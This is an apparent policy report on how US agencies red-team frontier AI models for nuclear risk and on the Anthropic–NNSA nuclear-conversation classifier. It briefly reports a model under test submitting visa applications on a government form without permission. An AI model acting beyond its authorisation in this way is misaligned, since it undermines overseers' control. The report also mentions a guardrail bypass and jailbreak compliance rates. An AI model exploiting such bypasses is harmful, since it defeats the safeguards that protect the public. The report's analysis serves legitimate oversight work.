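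Favaro told WIRED that NNSA had since been red-teaming "successive Claude models" in its secure cloud. This suggests a continuing programme but doesn't establish which models NNSA tested or whether it finished testing them before release. The latest public sign of this testing is the heading on radiological and nuclear risks in Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic appears to be the only developer that has publicly announced such tests, but NNSA planned to test more widely. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, quotes a line from the fiscal 2025 budget request about red-teaming "a wide range of open-source and industry" AI systems. The 2027 request includes a similar promise to give decision-makers information on the effects of both open-source and proprietary models. Both are statements of intent that name no models.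 NNSA could test an open-weight model without telling its developer, so the lack of announcements is weak evidence that it hasn't.

It is unclear whether NNSA has tested OpenAI's models. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reports that in January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put o1 or a related model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. The Washington Times (2025) adds that Venado was moving to a classified network. Scientists from all three weapons laboratories were to use the model, including for work on securing nuclear weapons and materials. The laboratories would therefore have had most of what a test requires: an OpenAI model, classified machines and cleared experts. OpenAI also promised that its own cleared researchers would review uses of the model and advise on AI safety. But all of this concerned the laboratories' own use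 of the model, and neither side announced that NNSA had tested how much it could help someone build a bomb.

Anthropic did not disclose the pilot's findings on Claude either, though it told Axios that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations. NNSA has not published a standard for how much nuclear help would make a model dangerous. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Claude did well or what would count as doing badly.

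The decision to build a filter is weak evidence of what the tests found. NNSA may have found answers that worried it, or the two may have wanted a precaution in place before models improved.

### Money, staff and computers

DOE funds AI model testing through its Nuclear Threat Science programme, which also pays for experiments, studies of reactor fuel and assessments of foreign weapons. DOE's budget tables don't list the testing separately. For fiscal 2026, DOE asked Congress for $190.5 million for the programme, partly to maintain a "repeatable framework" for assessing how AI could advance an adversary's nuclear capability. Congress gave the programme $148 million, almost the same as in each of the previous two years. DOE has requested $200.1 million for 2027.

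NNSA's 2027 budget request includes work on how AI tools combined with open-source computer codes could help an adversary. This work would cover what a model can do with software, which question-and-answer tests don't measure.

Testing AI models is a small part of NNSA's counterterrorism work, which is itself a small part of the agency. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues*, NNSA requested $27.44 billion for the weapons stockpile and $2.39 billion for nonproliferation and counterterrorism combined, which includes everything the counterterrorism office does.

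NNSA's staffing was unstable in 2025. In February the administration dismissed more than 300 NNSA employees according to press reports, or fewer than 50 according to DOE, and reversed most of the dismissals within days. In October, during a government shutdown, NNSA furloughed about 1,400 federal employees and kept fewer than 400 at work. Contractors run the weapons laboratories, so the furlough did not include the scientists there. The federal staff who manage programmes and deal with developers were more likely to be affected. These disruptions may have delayed tests, but the government has not said how they affected this work.

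NNSA's computing has improved more clearly than its staffing. On 30 June 2026, NNSA announced a cloud system, built with AWS, that connects its laboratories, plants and other sites (NNSA, 2026). It was the first cloud to receive enterprise authorisation for Secret/Restricted Data, which lets the agency's sites share it for such data.

The label combines a classification level with a category. Levels such as Secret and Top Secret reflect how much damage a leak would do, while Restricted Data is a separate category with its own access rules. A cloud approved for Top Secret material is not automatically allowed to hold Restricted Data. If the 2024 cloud lacked that permission, testers would have had to keep weapons secrets out of their prompts and compare Claude's answers with those secrets elsewhere. NNSA could also have approved the pilot separately. It has not said which happened.

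The new system could make testing easier because specialists at different laboratories could use Restricted Data while questioning the same copy of a model. But NNSA said the system was for product development, simulation, data analysis and the Genesis Mission, and did not mention testing models for misuse.

### Did testing continue after June 2026?

No public document settles whether NNSA kept testing after Trump rescinded NSM-25. The Department of Energy's web page *AI* says in the present tense that DOE leads the government's testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk "via NNSA". But the page is undated, so DOE may have written it while NSM-25 was in force.

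The 2027 budget request includes money for "timely evaluations" of frontier models. It covers the year that began on 1 October 2026, almost four months after the rescission.

NNSA could also test models through NSPM-11's company partnerships, which can include joint red-teaming. DOE, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had 120 days to form these partnerships with "willing" companies, according to law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI*. That period ended on 3 October.

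Anthropic's July system card for Claude Opus 5, however, offers some evidence that NNSA did not test that model. It reported outside testing by Britain's AI Security Institute but had no section on nuclear risk. But Anthropic had removed nuclear risk from its policy months earlier, so it might have left out a nuclear test even if NNSA had run one.

Anthropic's relations with the administration had also become strained. NDTV's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities In Classified US Government Systems*, an Associated Press story from June, reports that the administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and that the company responded by disabling both for all customers. The story also describes Anthropic and US intelligence agencies testing Mythos on classified government systems. The dispute had therefore not ended all classified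 cooperation, though searching government computers for flaws is different from testing a model's nuclear knowledge.

NNSA's silence is little evidence that it has stopped testing, because other agencies are just as guarded. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA's deputy director did not name the companies taking part in the government's new voluntary testing programme. NNSA probably still does some testing, since its programme, budget and expertise all outlasted the memorandum. There is much less reason to assume that it tests every frontier model, or does so before release.

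### A tester that is also a customer

NNSA uses AI heavily as well as testing it. DOE's web page describes AI models that speed up simulations of nuclear weapons, as well as digital copies of existing weapons that help predict how they will age. DOE hopes AI will "drastically reduce" the time needed to field a new weapon. Defense Daily's *NNSA Requests Information On AI capabilities In National Security* reports that in December 2025, a week after Trump launched the Genesis Mission, NNSA asked AI companies how it could bring their technology into its critical operations. The Aires Tide test vehicle is one product of this effort.

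This experience should make NNSA better at testing models. Scientists who use a model every day learn where it is reliable and which tasks it can finish, which a question-and-answer test may miss. They are also well placed to notice when a new model can help with work that the old one could not. An ability that helps a weapons designer at Los Alamos may also be one that should worry the counterterrorism office.

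It also brings NNSA close to the companies it has to judge. NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams, said at a conference run by AWS that the government "can no longer set the pace" in AI and has to keep up with industry (FedScoop, *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*). AWS supplies NNSA's new cloud and helped prepare Claude for the 2024 tests, and its parent company, Amazon, is a major investor in Anthropic. NNSA has reason to avoid a quarrel with these companies because it needs them for its weapons work and needs developers' consent to test their proprietary models.

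There is no public evidence that this has softened a finding. The counterterrorism office is separate from the office that runs the weapons programme, which gives some protection, but both answer to Williams. Because the results are secret, the most practical check would come from people outside NNSA who can read them, such as DOE's inspector general, cleared congressional staff or the British weapons scientists who already exchange classified work with Nuclear Threat Science.

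## How well does the nuclear filter built with NNSA work?

NNSA's testing of Claude led to one publicly known safeguard, a filter meant to detect conversations in which someone may want help with a nuclear weapon. The filter was already running on part of Claude's traffic when Anthropic announced it on 21 August 2025.

The filter is a classifier, a separate model that labels conversations about nuclear topics as harmful or harmless. It picks out the few that deserve a closer look from the many about power stations, cancer treatment, arms control and physics homework. Anthropic compares it to an email spam filter. It doesn't remove anything Claude has learned.

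### How Anthropic and NNSA built it

Anthropic built the classifier from NNSA's list of indicators, which separate possible weapons work from ordinary talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The list is unclassified but controlled, meaning the government limits who may hold it.

NNSA could not share classified information and Anthropic could not share its users' chats, so they tested the classifier on synthetic conversations. NNSA supplied some example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds of test cases, some concerning and some harmless. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked that the scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the cycle. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* gives the number of prompts as more than 300.

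Repeated testing and adjustment improve a classifier, but reusing the same prompts can inflate its scores because it learns to handle those prompts better than new ones. Engineers usually prevent this by holding back some examples until the final test. Anthropic doesn't say whether it did this, and Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reports that the company used synthetic prompts for both training and testing. If the two sets overlapped, the published scores are too high. Anthropic calls the testing preliminary.

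### What the scores mean

The classifier flagged 94.8 per cent of the prompts about nuclear weapons and missed the other 5.2 per cent. It flagged none of the harmless prompts. Overall, 96.2 per cent of its labels were right. Axios reported that the 5.2 per cent were harmless conversations labelled as harmful, and later corrected its story.

Anthropic did not publish the number of harmless prompts, but it can be estimated from the published percentages. Every error was a missed harmful prompt, and these misses made up 3.8 per cent of all prompts and 5.2 per cent of the harmful ones. About 73 per cent of the prompts (3.8 divided by 5.2) were therefore harmful. In a test of 300 prompts, that is about 220 harmful prompts, of which the classifier missed 11 or 12, and only about 80 harmless ones.

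The 96 per cent accuracy figure that Anthropic put first in its announcement is a poor guide to how well the filter works in everyday use, because accuracy depends on the mix of prompts and almost all real conversations about nuclear subjects are harmless. If one in 10,000 were harmful, a filter that never flagged anything would be 99.99 per cent accurate but useless. The two error rates, the share of harmful conversations the filter misses and the share of harmless ones it flags, are more informative.

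The test measured the detection rate fairly precisely. The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of about 220 harmful synthetic prompts, which is compatible with a true rate of roughly 91 to 97 per cent if real plotters' prompts resemble the synthetic ones. Engineers can raise the rate by lowering the score at which the classifier flags a conversation, but it would then flag more harmless users.

### How many false alarms could there be?

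A small test with no false alarms doesn't show that the true rate is zero. If the classifier wrongly flagged 2 per cent of harmless conversations, it would still have about a 5 per cent chance (0.98^150) of flagging none in a test of 150.

If a filter raises no false alarms on n harmless prompts, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. If half of Anthropic's 300 prompts had been harmless, the limit would be 3/150, or 2 per cent, which is 20,000 wrong flags in a million harmless nuclear conversations. The published figures imply only about 80 harmless prompts, which raises the limit to nearly 4 per cent, or 37,500 wrong flags. The true rate may be far lower than these upper limits.

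The table uses invented numbers for illustration. In this example, the classifier checks a million harmless nuclear conversations and 100 harmful ones, and it catches 95 of the harmful ones. A reviewer spends five minutes on each flag.

| True false-alarm rate | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are harmful | Reviewers' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | About 1 in 2 | 16 hours |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | About 1 in 12 | 91 hours |
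| 2% | 20,000 | About 1 in 210 | 1,675 hours |
| 3.75% | 37,500 | About 1 in 400 | 3,133 hours |

The published test results are consistent with every row of the table. In the top row, one person could review the flags in two days, and half of them would matter. At 2 per cent, reviewing them would take most of a year, and a tired reviewer who has just cleared 200 harmless chats may well clear the harmful one by mistake.

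A larger test could rule out a false-positive rate above 0.1 per cent if the filter handled about 3,000 harmless prompts without an error. Most of those prompts would be easy to produce, since textbooks and newspapers contain many harmless nuclear questions, but NNSA would have to help label the borderline ones.

### What it means for students and engineers

False alarms probably affect some users much more than others, although the calculation treats them as random. A student on a course about nuclear inspections might ask how inspectors would notice that a country had diverted uranium from its power programme. Her questions are ordinary coursework, but they share much of their vocabulary with a weapons project. A classifier that misjudges one of them may misjudge the next ten as well. Reactor engineers, historians of the bomb and arms control officials could have the same trouble, while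 most other users would never notice the filter.

The harm from a wrong flag depends on what Anthropic does with it. The company describes the filter as monitoring, so a flag should lead to a review rather than automatic refusal. But it warns that an overcautious system might refuse legitimate nuclear engineering coursework. Briefly's *Anthropic scanning Claude chats for DIY nuke queries* notes that Anthropic already uses other classifiers to find misuse and ban accounts. A student who lost her account over a wrong flag would need a way to appeal to a person who understands the subject.

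### What changed with real conversations

Anthropic soon found false alarms that its test had missed. Events in the Middle East in 2025 led more people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic already had a second stage, called hierarchical summarisation, which reviews several flagged conversations together and used that extra context to correctly identify these as harmless.

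The second stage makes the table less alarming. If it cleared 95 per cent of 20,000 wrong flags, people would have only 1,000 left to read. But it could also clear a harmful conversation by mistake. Anthropic has given no figures for how often it does either, so nobody outside the company can work out how well the two stages perform together.

There is less evidence that the filter catches real threats. In Anthropic's example of a success, it flagged deliberately concerning prompts from the company's own red-teamers, who were doing their routine work and didn't know the filter was running. This is a better test than one the participants know about, but Anthropic does not say how many prompts there were or whether any got through. It also does not report catching an outsider with a real plan, though there may have been none to catch.

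Harmful conversations that the filter misses are harder to count than false alarms, because nobody reviews the conversations it lets through. Anthropic could estimate the number by reading a random sample of unflagged nuclear conversations, but harmful ones are so rare that even a large sample might contain none. Testing the filter with planted conversations, as the red-teamers did, is probably more practical.

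Anthropic also launched the filter on only part of Claude's traffic, calling it an experimental addition to its safeguards. The company did not disclose the share, so the filter's overall detection rate can't be calculated. If it screened a quarter of all conversations, for example, it would catch about 24 of every 100 harmful ones, rather than the 95 it would catch if it screened them all. Anthropic may have extended the filter since, but it does not appear to have published newer figures.

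### What the critics said

In October 2025, Matthew Gault asked in WIRED whether the plan would work. The plan's critics objected that the danger was speculative, that secrecy kept outsiders from checking the filter, and that a private company was gaining sensitive knowledge.

Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety and is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, called Anthropic's promise both a magic trick and "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, it can't reveal any and the classifier serves no purpose. Her argument also casts some doubt on the indicators, because NNSA drew them up after testing a model that, on her account, could produce little dangerous information.

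Anthropic argues that it needs to watch for dangerous knowledge as models become more capable. It is easier to build a filter before a model becomes dangerous than to rush one out afterwards. Even a model that knows no secrets can help a plotter by gathering and explaining public material. A filter could also identify someone who is trying to build a bomb, even if Claude's answers are no use to them. So Khlaaf's objection counts against the idea that Claude was already dangerous in 2025, for which neither Anthropic nor NNSA has published evidence, but it doesn't make the filter pointless.

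The complaint about secrecy is partly right. Outsiders can't see the indicators or the test prompts, but publishing them would help people evade the filter. NNSA checked the labels and has no product to sell, but it also wrote the list of indicators, so it was partly evaluating its own work. Anthropic could publish the number of harmless prompts, the false-alarm rate among real users and the share of flags that reviewers dismissed without revealing anything about weapons, because these figures all concern innocent conversations. Readers could use them to answer most of the questions that the 2025 test left open.

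The arrangement was meant to limit how much sensitive knowledge Anthropic received. NNSA kept its classified findings and gave the company a list written for people outside government. That list is still sensitive enough for the government to control, because it shows what worries the country's weapons experts. Anthropic wanted the whole industry to adopt the safeguard, but the risk of a leak grows with each company that receives a copy of the list.

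### Have other developers adopted it?

Anthropic said it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so that any developer could build something similar with NNSA. An Anthropic spokesperson told FedScoop that others could easily implement the tool.

No other developer appears to have announced that it has adopted the filter Anthropic built with NNSA. The Frontier Model Forum's update of January 2026, five months after the launch, links to Anthropic's work as an example of a safeguard that companies could apply, but names no company that had adopted it. The Forum's page on its nuclear work lists the Axios story about the launch and also names no adopters. This is weak evidence that nobody has copied the filter, since the Forum is cautious about what it publishes on nuclear threats and a company might prefer not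 to publicize its monitoring.

Adoption may also be harder than the spokesperson suggested. Another developer would need NNSA's agreement to receive the list, staff to turn it into a classifier, and reviewers to handle the flags. It would also have to test the classifier on its own users' conversations, which may be quite different from Claude's. All this work would address a risk that the Frontier Model Forum considers limited mainly by access to nuclear material rather than by knowledge.

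Wide adoption of the filter would matter a good deal, because someone it catches on Claude can try another company's model. Even wide adoption would not cover open-weight models running on a user's own computer, where no company sees the conversation.

### Did the 2026 dispute end the partnership?

On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving them six months to phase it out, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Claude was then available across Livermore, one of the three weapons laboratories, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026).

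The dispute between Trump and Anthropic extended to NNSA within days. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reports that a spokesperson told the Exchange Monitor that DOE was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". The statement doesn't mention the filter or the red-teaming, and DOE does not seem to have announced the outcome of the review. In March, a DOE technology official said the department was preparing for the six-month deadline by adding other companies' models, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department taps Tech Force for development skills*.

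Judge Rita Lin, in California, then gave DOE more time by issuing a preliminary injunction on 26 March that paused the phase-out. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* explains that she ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August, finding that the government had punished the company for its public criticism. In FedScoop's *Energy IT shop not interested in Grok, Perplexity*, published between the two rulings, DOE's chief information officer, Dawn Zimmer, said the department was "grandfathered in" because it had bought Claude in 2024. Livermore and two other DOE laboratories were trying Claude for writing software.

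In a separate case, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against Anthropic on 25 September, voting 2–1 to uphold a second designation that rests on a different procurement law. According to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, the decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that the Pentagon has since stopped using all Anthropic products. NNSA belongs to DOE, so the Pentagon's decision does not directly end NNSA's work with the company. But the weapons laboratories do some work for the Pentagon, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors on defence programmes to treat the restrictions as active.

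The rest of the administration has not taken a consistent position on Anthropic. In early September Howard Lutnick, whose Commerce Department includes CAISI, said that the government and Anthropic were "in tune together". A day later a senior Pentagon official posted that the company was still a designated risk, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues*.

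None of this would switch the filter off, because it runs on Anthropic's own systems, checks the company's own users, and needs no federal contract. But a break with NNSA would gradually make the filter less effective. The indicators came from red-teaming models that are now well out of date, and a newer model may be able to help in ways the original list does not cover. Anthropic could retrain the classifier alone, but it would have nobody with access to classified nuclear information to tell it whether the labels were still right.

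NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum on AI and national security, allows waivers for test and evaluation arrangements. A waiver could let NNSA carry out new red-teaming and further checks of the filter. Neither NNSA nor Anthropic appears to have said whether they have used one.

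## Can anyone stop the release of a dangerous model?

No published law lets a federal agency forbid the release of a model because of nuclear risk. If NNSA's specialists found that an unreleased model would give a plotter real help with a nuclear weapon, somebody would have to tell the developer, and it would be up to the developer to fix the model, limit who can use it or hold it back. In June 2026, however, the Commerce Department used export law to force two Anthropic models off the market for almost three weeks, and a future Commerce Secretary might try the same over a nuclear finding.

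### Who tells the developer?

CAISI is still the developers' main point of contact in government, but its duty to pass on other agencies' findings, including NNSA's, ended with NSM-25. NNSA can still speak to a developer directly, as it did with Anthropic. It would probably go through CAISI to reach a company it has never worked with.

CAISI gets access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in August 2024, giving CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not cover other frontier developers or provide for telling the public about the tests. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give similar access in May 2026, according to Claims Journal's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). As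 publicly described, the agreements let CAISI test a model and comment on it, but not delay its release.

Commerce said in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Few of the results are public. The best-documented early evaluations are joint tests with Britain in late 2024. They covered biology, hacking and software development, and were run on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says the agreements focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, which fits the old arrangement that left nuclear risk to DOE.

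Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, recently built a 600-question chemistry test with CAISI and ran about 30 frontier models on it. FedScoop reports that the best models answered about two-thirds of the questions correctly. They also answered most of the questions they had recognised as possibly dangerous. A nuclear version of the test would need question writers with security clearances.

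In November 2024 Commerce set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce to bring the government's experts together. The AI Safety Institute chaired it, and its members came from DOE and ten of its national laboratories, the Pentagon, DHS and the National Institutes of Health. Its subjects included nuclear and radiological security. In May 2026, a month before Trump rescinded NSM-25, Commerce said that agencies regularly gave feedback on evaluations through the taskforce. TRAINS never had the power to block a model, and because no statute created it, its members could stop meeting without any public decision.

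CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, from November 2026. Its new director lost the job within days in April, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST, CAISI's parent institute, is now also its acting director. The center has also stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told AP that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

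Critics of that arrangement fear that officials could soften findings to please the industry, while others hope it will bring CAISI more influence and money. Both outcomes are plausible for a nuclear finding. Direct access to the White House would let CAISI quickly warn people a company would listen to, but it would also let those people play down the warning before Congress heard of it.

NIST, CAISI's parent institute, formed a newer link to DOE in August, when it signed a memorandum with the Office of Science to work on AI under the Genesis Mission, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The Office of Science funds civilian research and is separate from NNSA, the part of DOE that tests for nuclear risk.

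### How Commerce took two models off the market

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, expressly creates no licensing requirement for new models. The administration had considered mandatory reviews but dropped the idea, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). Ten days after the signing, Commerce sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

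Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's guardrails that gave users a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identifies the partner as Amazon.

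Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence and takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power to put interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

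Lawyers doubt that these powers extend that far. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, Commerce's export bureau, BIS, said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Anthropic's customers send questions to its servers and never receive the model. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote use under export control, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power. According to an essay for the Harvard Law Review, Commerce might have had a better case if its letter had controlled particular dangerous outputs, which do reach the user, rather than the models as a whole.

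A Fable 5 customer with staff in Canada asked a court to strike down the letter. Commerce withdrew the controls soon afterwards, which may have left the court with little to decide. The department let selected organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on both models four days later. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, by Ghaffary and Eastland, reports that in return, according to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Anthropic promised to deter and address security risks and to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. Lutnick also announced that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable, less than a month after Trump had signed an order disclaiming any approval scheme.

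A letter about nuclear risk might have a stronger legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the export statute lets Commerce tell a company that it needs a licence for activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has used this power fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. If NNSA found that a model gave expert help with a bomb, Commerce could at least cite a purpose that Congress wrote into the law. It would still have to show that answering a foreigner's questions counts as an export.

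Even a lawful letter would leave a large gap, because export law restricts access by foreigners. Americans lost access to Fable only because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality. A developer with a reliable check could keep serving every US citizen, including one planning an attack.

### Requests and promises

The government can also ask a developer to limit a release. While Fable was offline, the White House asked OpenAI to launch GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners that officials had approved. OpenAI agreed, but objected to this kind of government access process becoming "the long-term default". Commerce had just shut down a rival's best models, so OpenAI's agreement is weak evidence of how developers would respond to a request with no threat behind it.

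The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine foresaw this problem in the June order, warning that a formally voluntary review can become a "soft mandate" if officials use the time before release to extract concessions. Trump had postponed an almost identical order in May because he feared it would hold back American companies. The version he signed differs mainly in giving the government access to a model up to 30 days before release, down from 90.

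Outsiders will find it hard to judge the rules for that review. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes a White House meeting in early August with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the administration finalised its testing framework that month but still had not published it in September. People familiar with the process told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that they still did not know which models it covers or who in government reviews them. The review concerns only hacking under Trump's order.

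In October the Super Intelligence Force took a harder line and told AI companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). It was responding to Anthropic's disclosure that a model under test had submitted visa applications through a public State Department form, 19 in August and one in May. The group called this a national security duty, but UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays Axios' reporting, found no stated means of checking compliance and no penalty. The instruction also concerns models that act without permission, so it is unclear whether a developer would have to report a model that obediently helped a user with a weapon.

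Developers may hold a model back under their own policies. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act gives such policies some legal force by requiring large developers to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But each company writes its own framework and decides what would make it delay a release. The main safety policies of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer have a nuclear threshold that could trigger a delay.

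Contracts give the government limited influence over a model's release. An agency can insist on tests before it installs a model and can stop buying from a developer that ignores a warning. But it cannot use a purchase contract to control what the developer sells to others unless the developer agrees. For example, the public could still subscribe to Claude after the Pentagon stopped using it altogether in 2026.

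The newest promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor and put an independent board committee in charge of the results. The accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as areas to monitor. It does not name nuclear weapons, although its wording leaves room for other dangers.

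The accord gives the government no part in deciding whether a model is released. A company's board committee could block a release, but its members answer to shareholders. AP reports that the administration has not explained how it will monitor compliance with the accord. The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards, which Crowell & Moring warns could raise antitrust concerns. Private plaintiffs are already suing developers for allegedly coordinating to slow AI down. A company that holds back a model on its own faces little antitrust risk, but rivals that agree to hold back together might be sued.

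### Models that nobody can recall

Anthropic could withdraw Fable within hours because the model ran on servers the company controlled. The developer of an open-weight model can take down the official download, but everyone who already has a copy can keep using and sharing it. Testers who examine such a model after its release can warn the people who guard nuclear material what to expect, but by then it is too late to keep the model from anyone.

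Testing before release and any legal power to delay a release therefore matter most for open-weight models. Rozenshtein considers model weights the clearest fit for export controls, because they are the technology itself and anyone who has them can run the model. But the government would have to apply those controls before the weights are published, because US export rules generally do not cover technology that anyone can freely obtain. The Biden administration's rule on exporting weights, which the Trump administration declined to enforce, exempted models whose weights were already public.

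US agencies have even less control over foreign developers, who need no American permission to publish a model and have no agreement to show it to CAISI in advance. CAISI can still test models after they are published. In September 2025 it reported on several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found that a common method of bypassing safeguards made one of them comply with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models in the comparison. American users could take that as a reason to choose another model, but the report had no effect on the copies already in circulation.

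Commerce can ban foreign software that it considers a national security risk, as it did in 2024 with antivirus products from the Russian company Kaspersky. It could use the same power to stop a Chinese developer from serving customers in the United States. Such a ban would not affect a plotter elsewhere, and one in the United States could run a downloaded copy that no company monitors. Limits on chip exports may slow foreign developers, but they do not affect a model that already exists.

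Developers use their best models internally first, often long before release, and may never release some of them because of the risk of misuse. O'Brien makes this point in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order* (Rosen and O'Brien), a collection of comments from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and wants the government's assessments to include these internal models. For nuclear risk, the main danger is theft. A foreign government that stole the weights would have the model even if it was never released, possibly before the developer had finished adding safeguards.

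### What Congress has proposed

In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework for models that might help with nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber attacks. Developers would have needed a licence before release, and the licence would have determined how widely they could share the model. They could have released the weights of a low-risk model openly, but might have had to limit a riskier one to vetted customers.

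The senators were undecided about whether a new interagency body, a new agency, Commerce or DOE should run the scheme. Commerce already had testers and export officers, while DOE had supercomputers and the nuclear expertise. The bill that followed in December 2024, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, would have created a new review office in Commerce. It lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later, and Romney retired from the Senate the same day.

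The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would give the job to DOE instead. The department would set up a programme to test the most advanced systems, including with classified tests, and developers would have to provide what it needed, including weights and training data if asked. A company that released such a system without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

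Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would settle who tests for nuclear risk by giving the job to DOE, which already includes NNSA and the weapons laboratories. But its ban on release applies only to developers that refuse to take part, so a developer that cooperated could still release a model that did badly in testing. DOE would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, and Congress could then decide whether to add a power to block releases.

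Hawley was still urging his colleagues to pass the bill in June 2026, after Trump signed his order. If this Congress does not pass it before ending on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again. The same deadline applies to the Remote Access Security Act and the FRONTIER Act, which Congress was considering in October. According to Crowell & Moring, the FRONTIER Act would turn many of the accord's principles into law, including internal risk management and outside evaluation. The Congressional Research Service also lists the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would provide for security testing of frontier models but was only a discussion draft in July.

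### Should review be mandatory?

Supporters of a mandatory review argue that a voluntary one misses the developers that most need it. A company that is careless or in a hurry can legally decline to send its model to CAISI, while a careful one will probably send it anyway. After the June order, Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI asked Congress to make reviews compulsory.

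The Fable episode strengthened their case, even for people who distrust regulation, by showing that the government will intervene when it is alarmed enough, whether or not Congress has written rules. Commerce acted by private letter, on disputed facts, against a company that was already in court with the Pentagon. The government reportedly had no plans to treat other models with similar hacking skills the same way. A statute could set one standard for every developer and give companies a way to appeal. Days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a government power to block models that outside assessors judged unacceptably dangerous, with protection against political favouritism.

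Trump objects that reviews would make the United States lose its lead over China. A delay of a few weeks seems unlikely to do that by itself, but delays could grow if the reviewers were short of staff. An office with CAISI's budget and turnover would struggle to examine every frontier model on time, and developers would have to wait. Theo Bearman, another of the institute's researchers, notes that outside evaluators have already had trouble reaching firm conclusions in the time companies give them. Paying for more testers would answer Trump's objection better than keeping the review voluntary.

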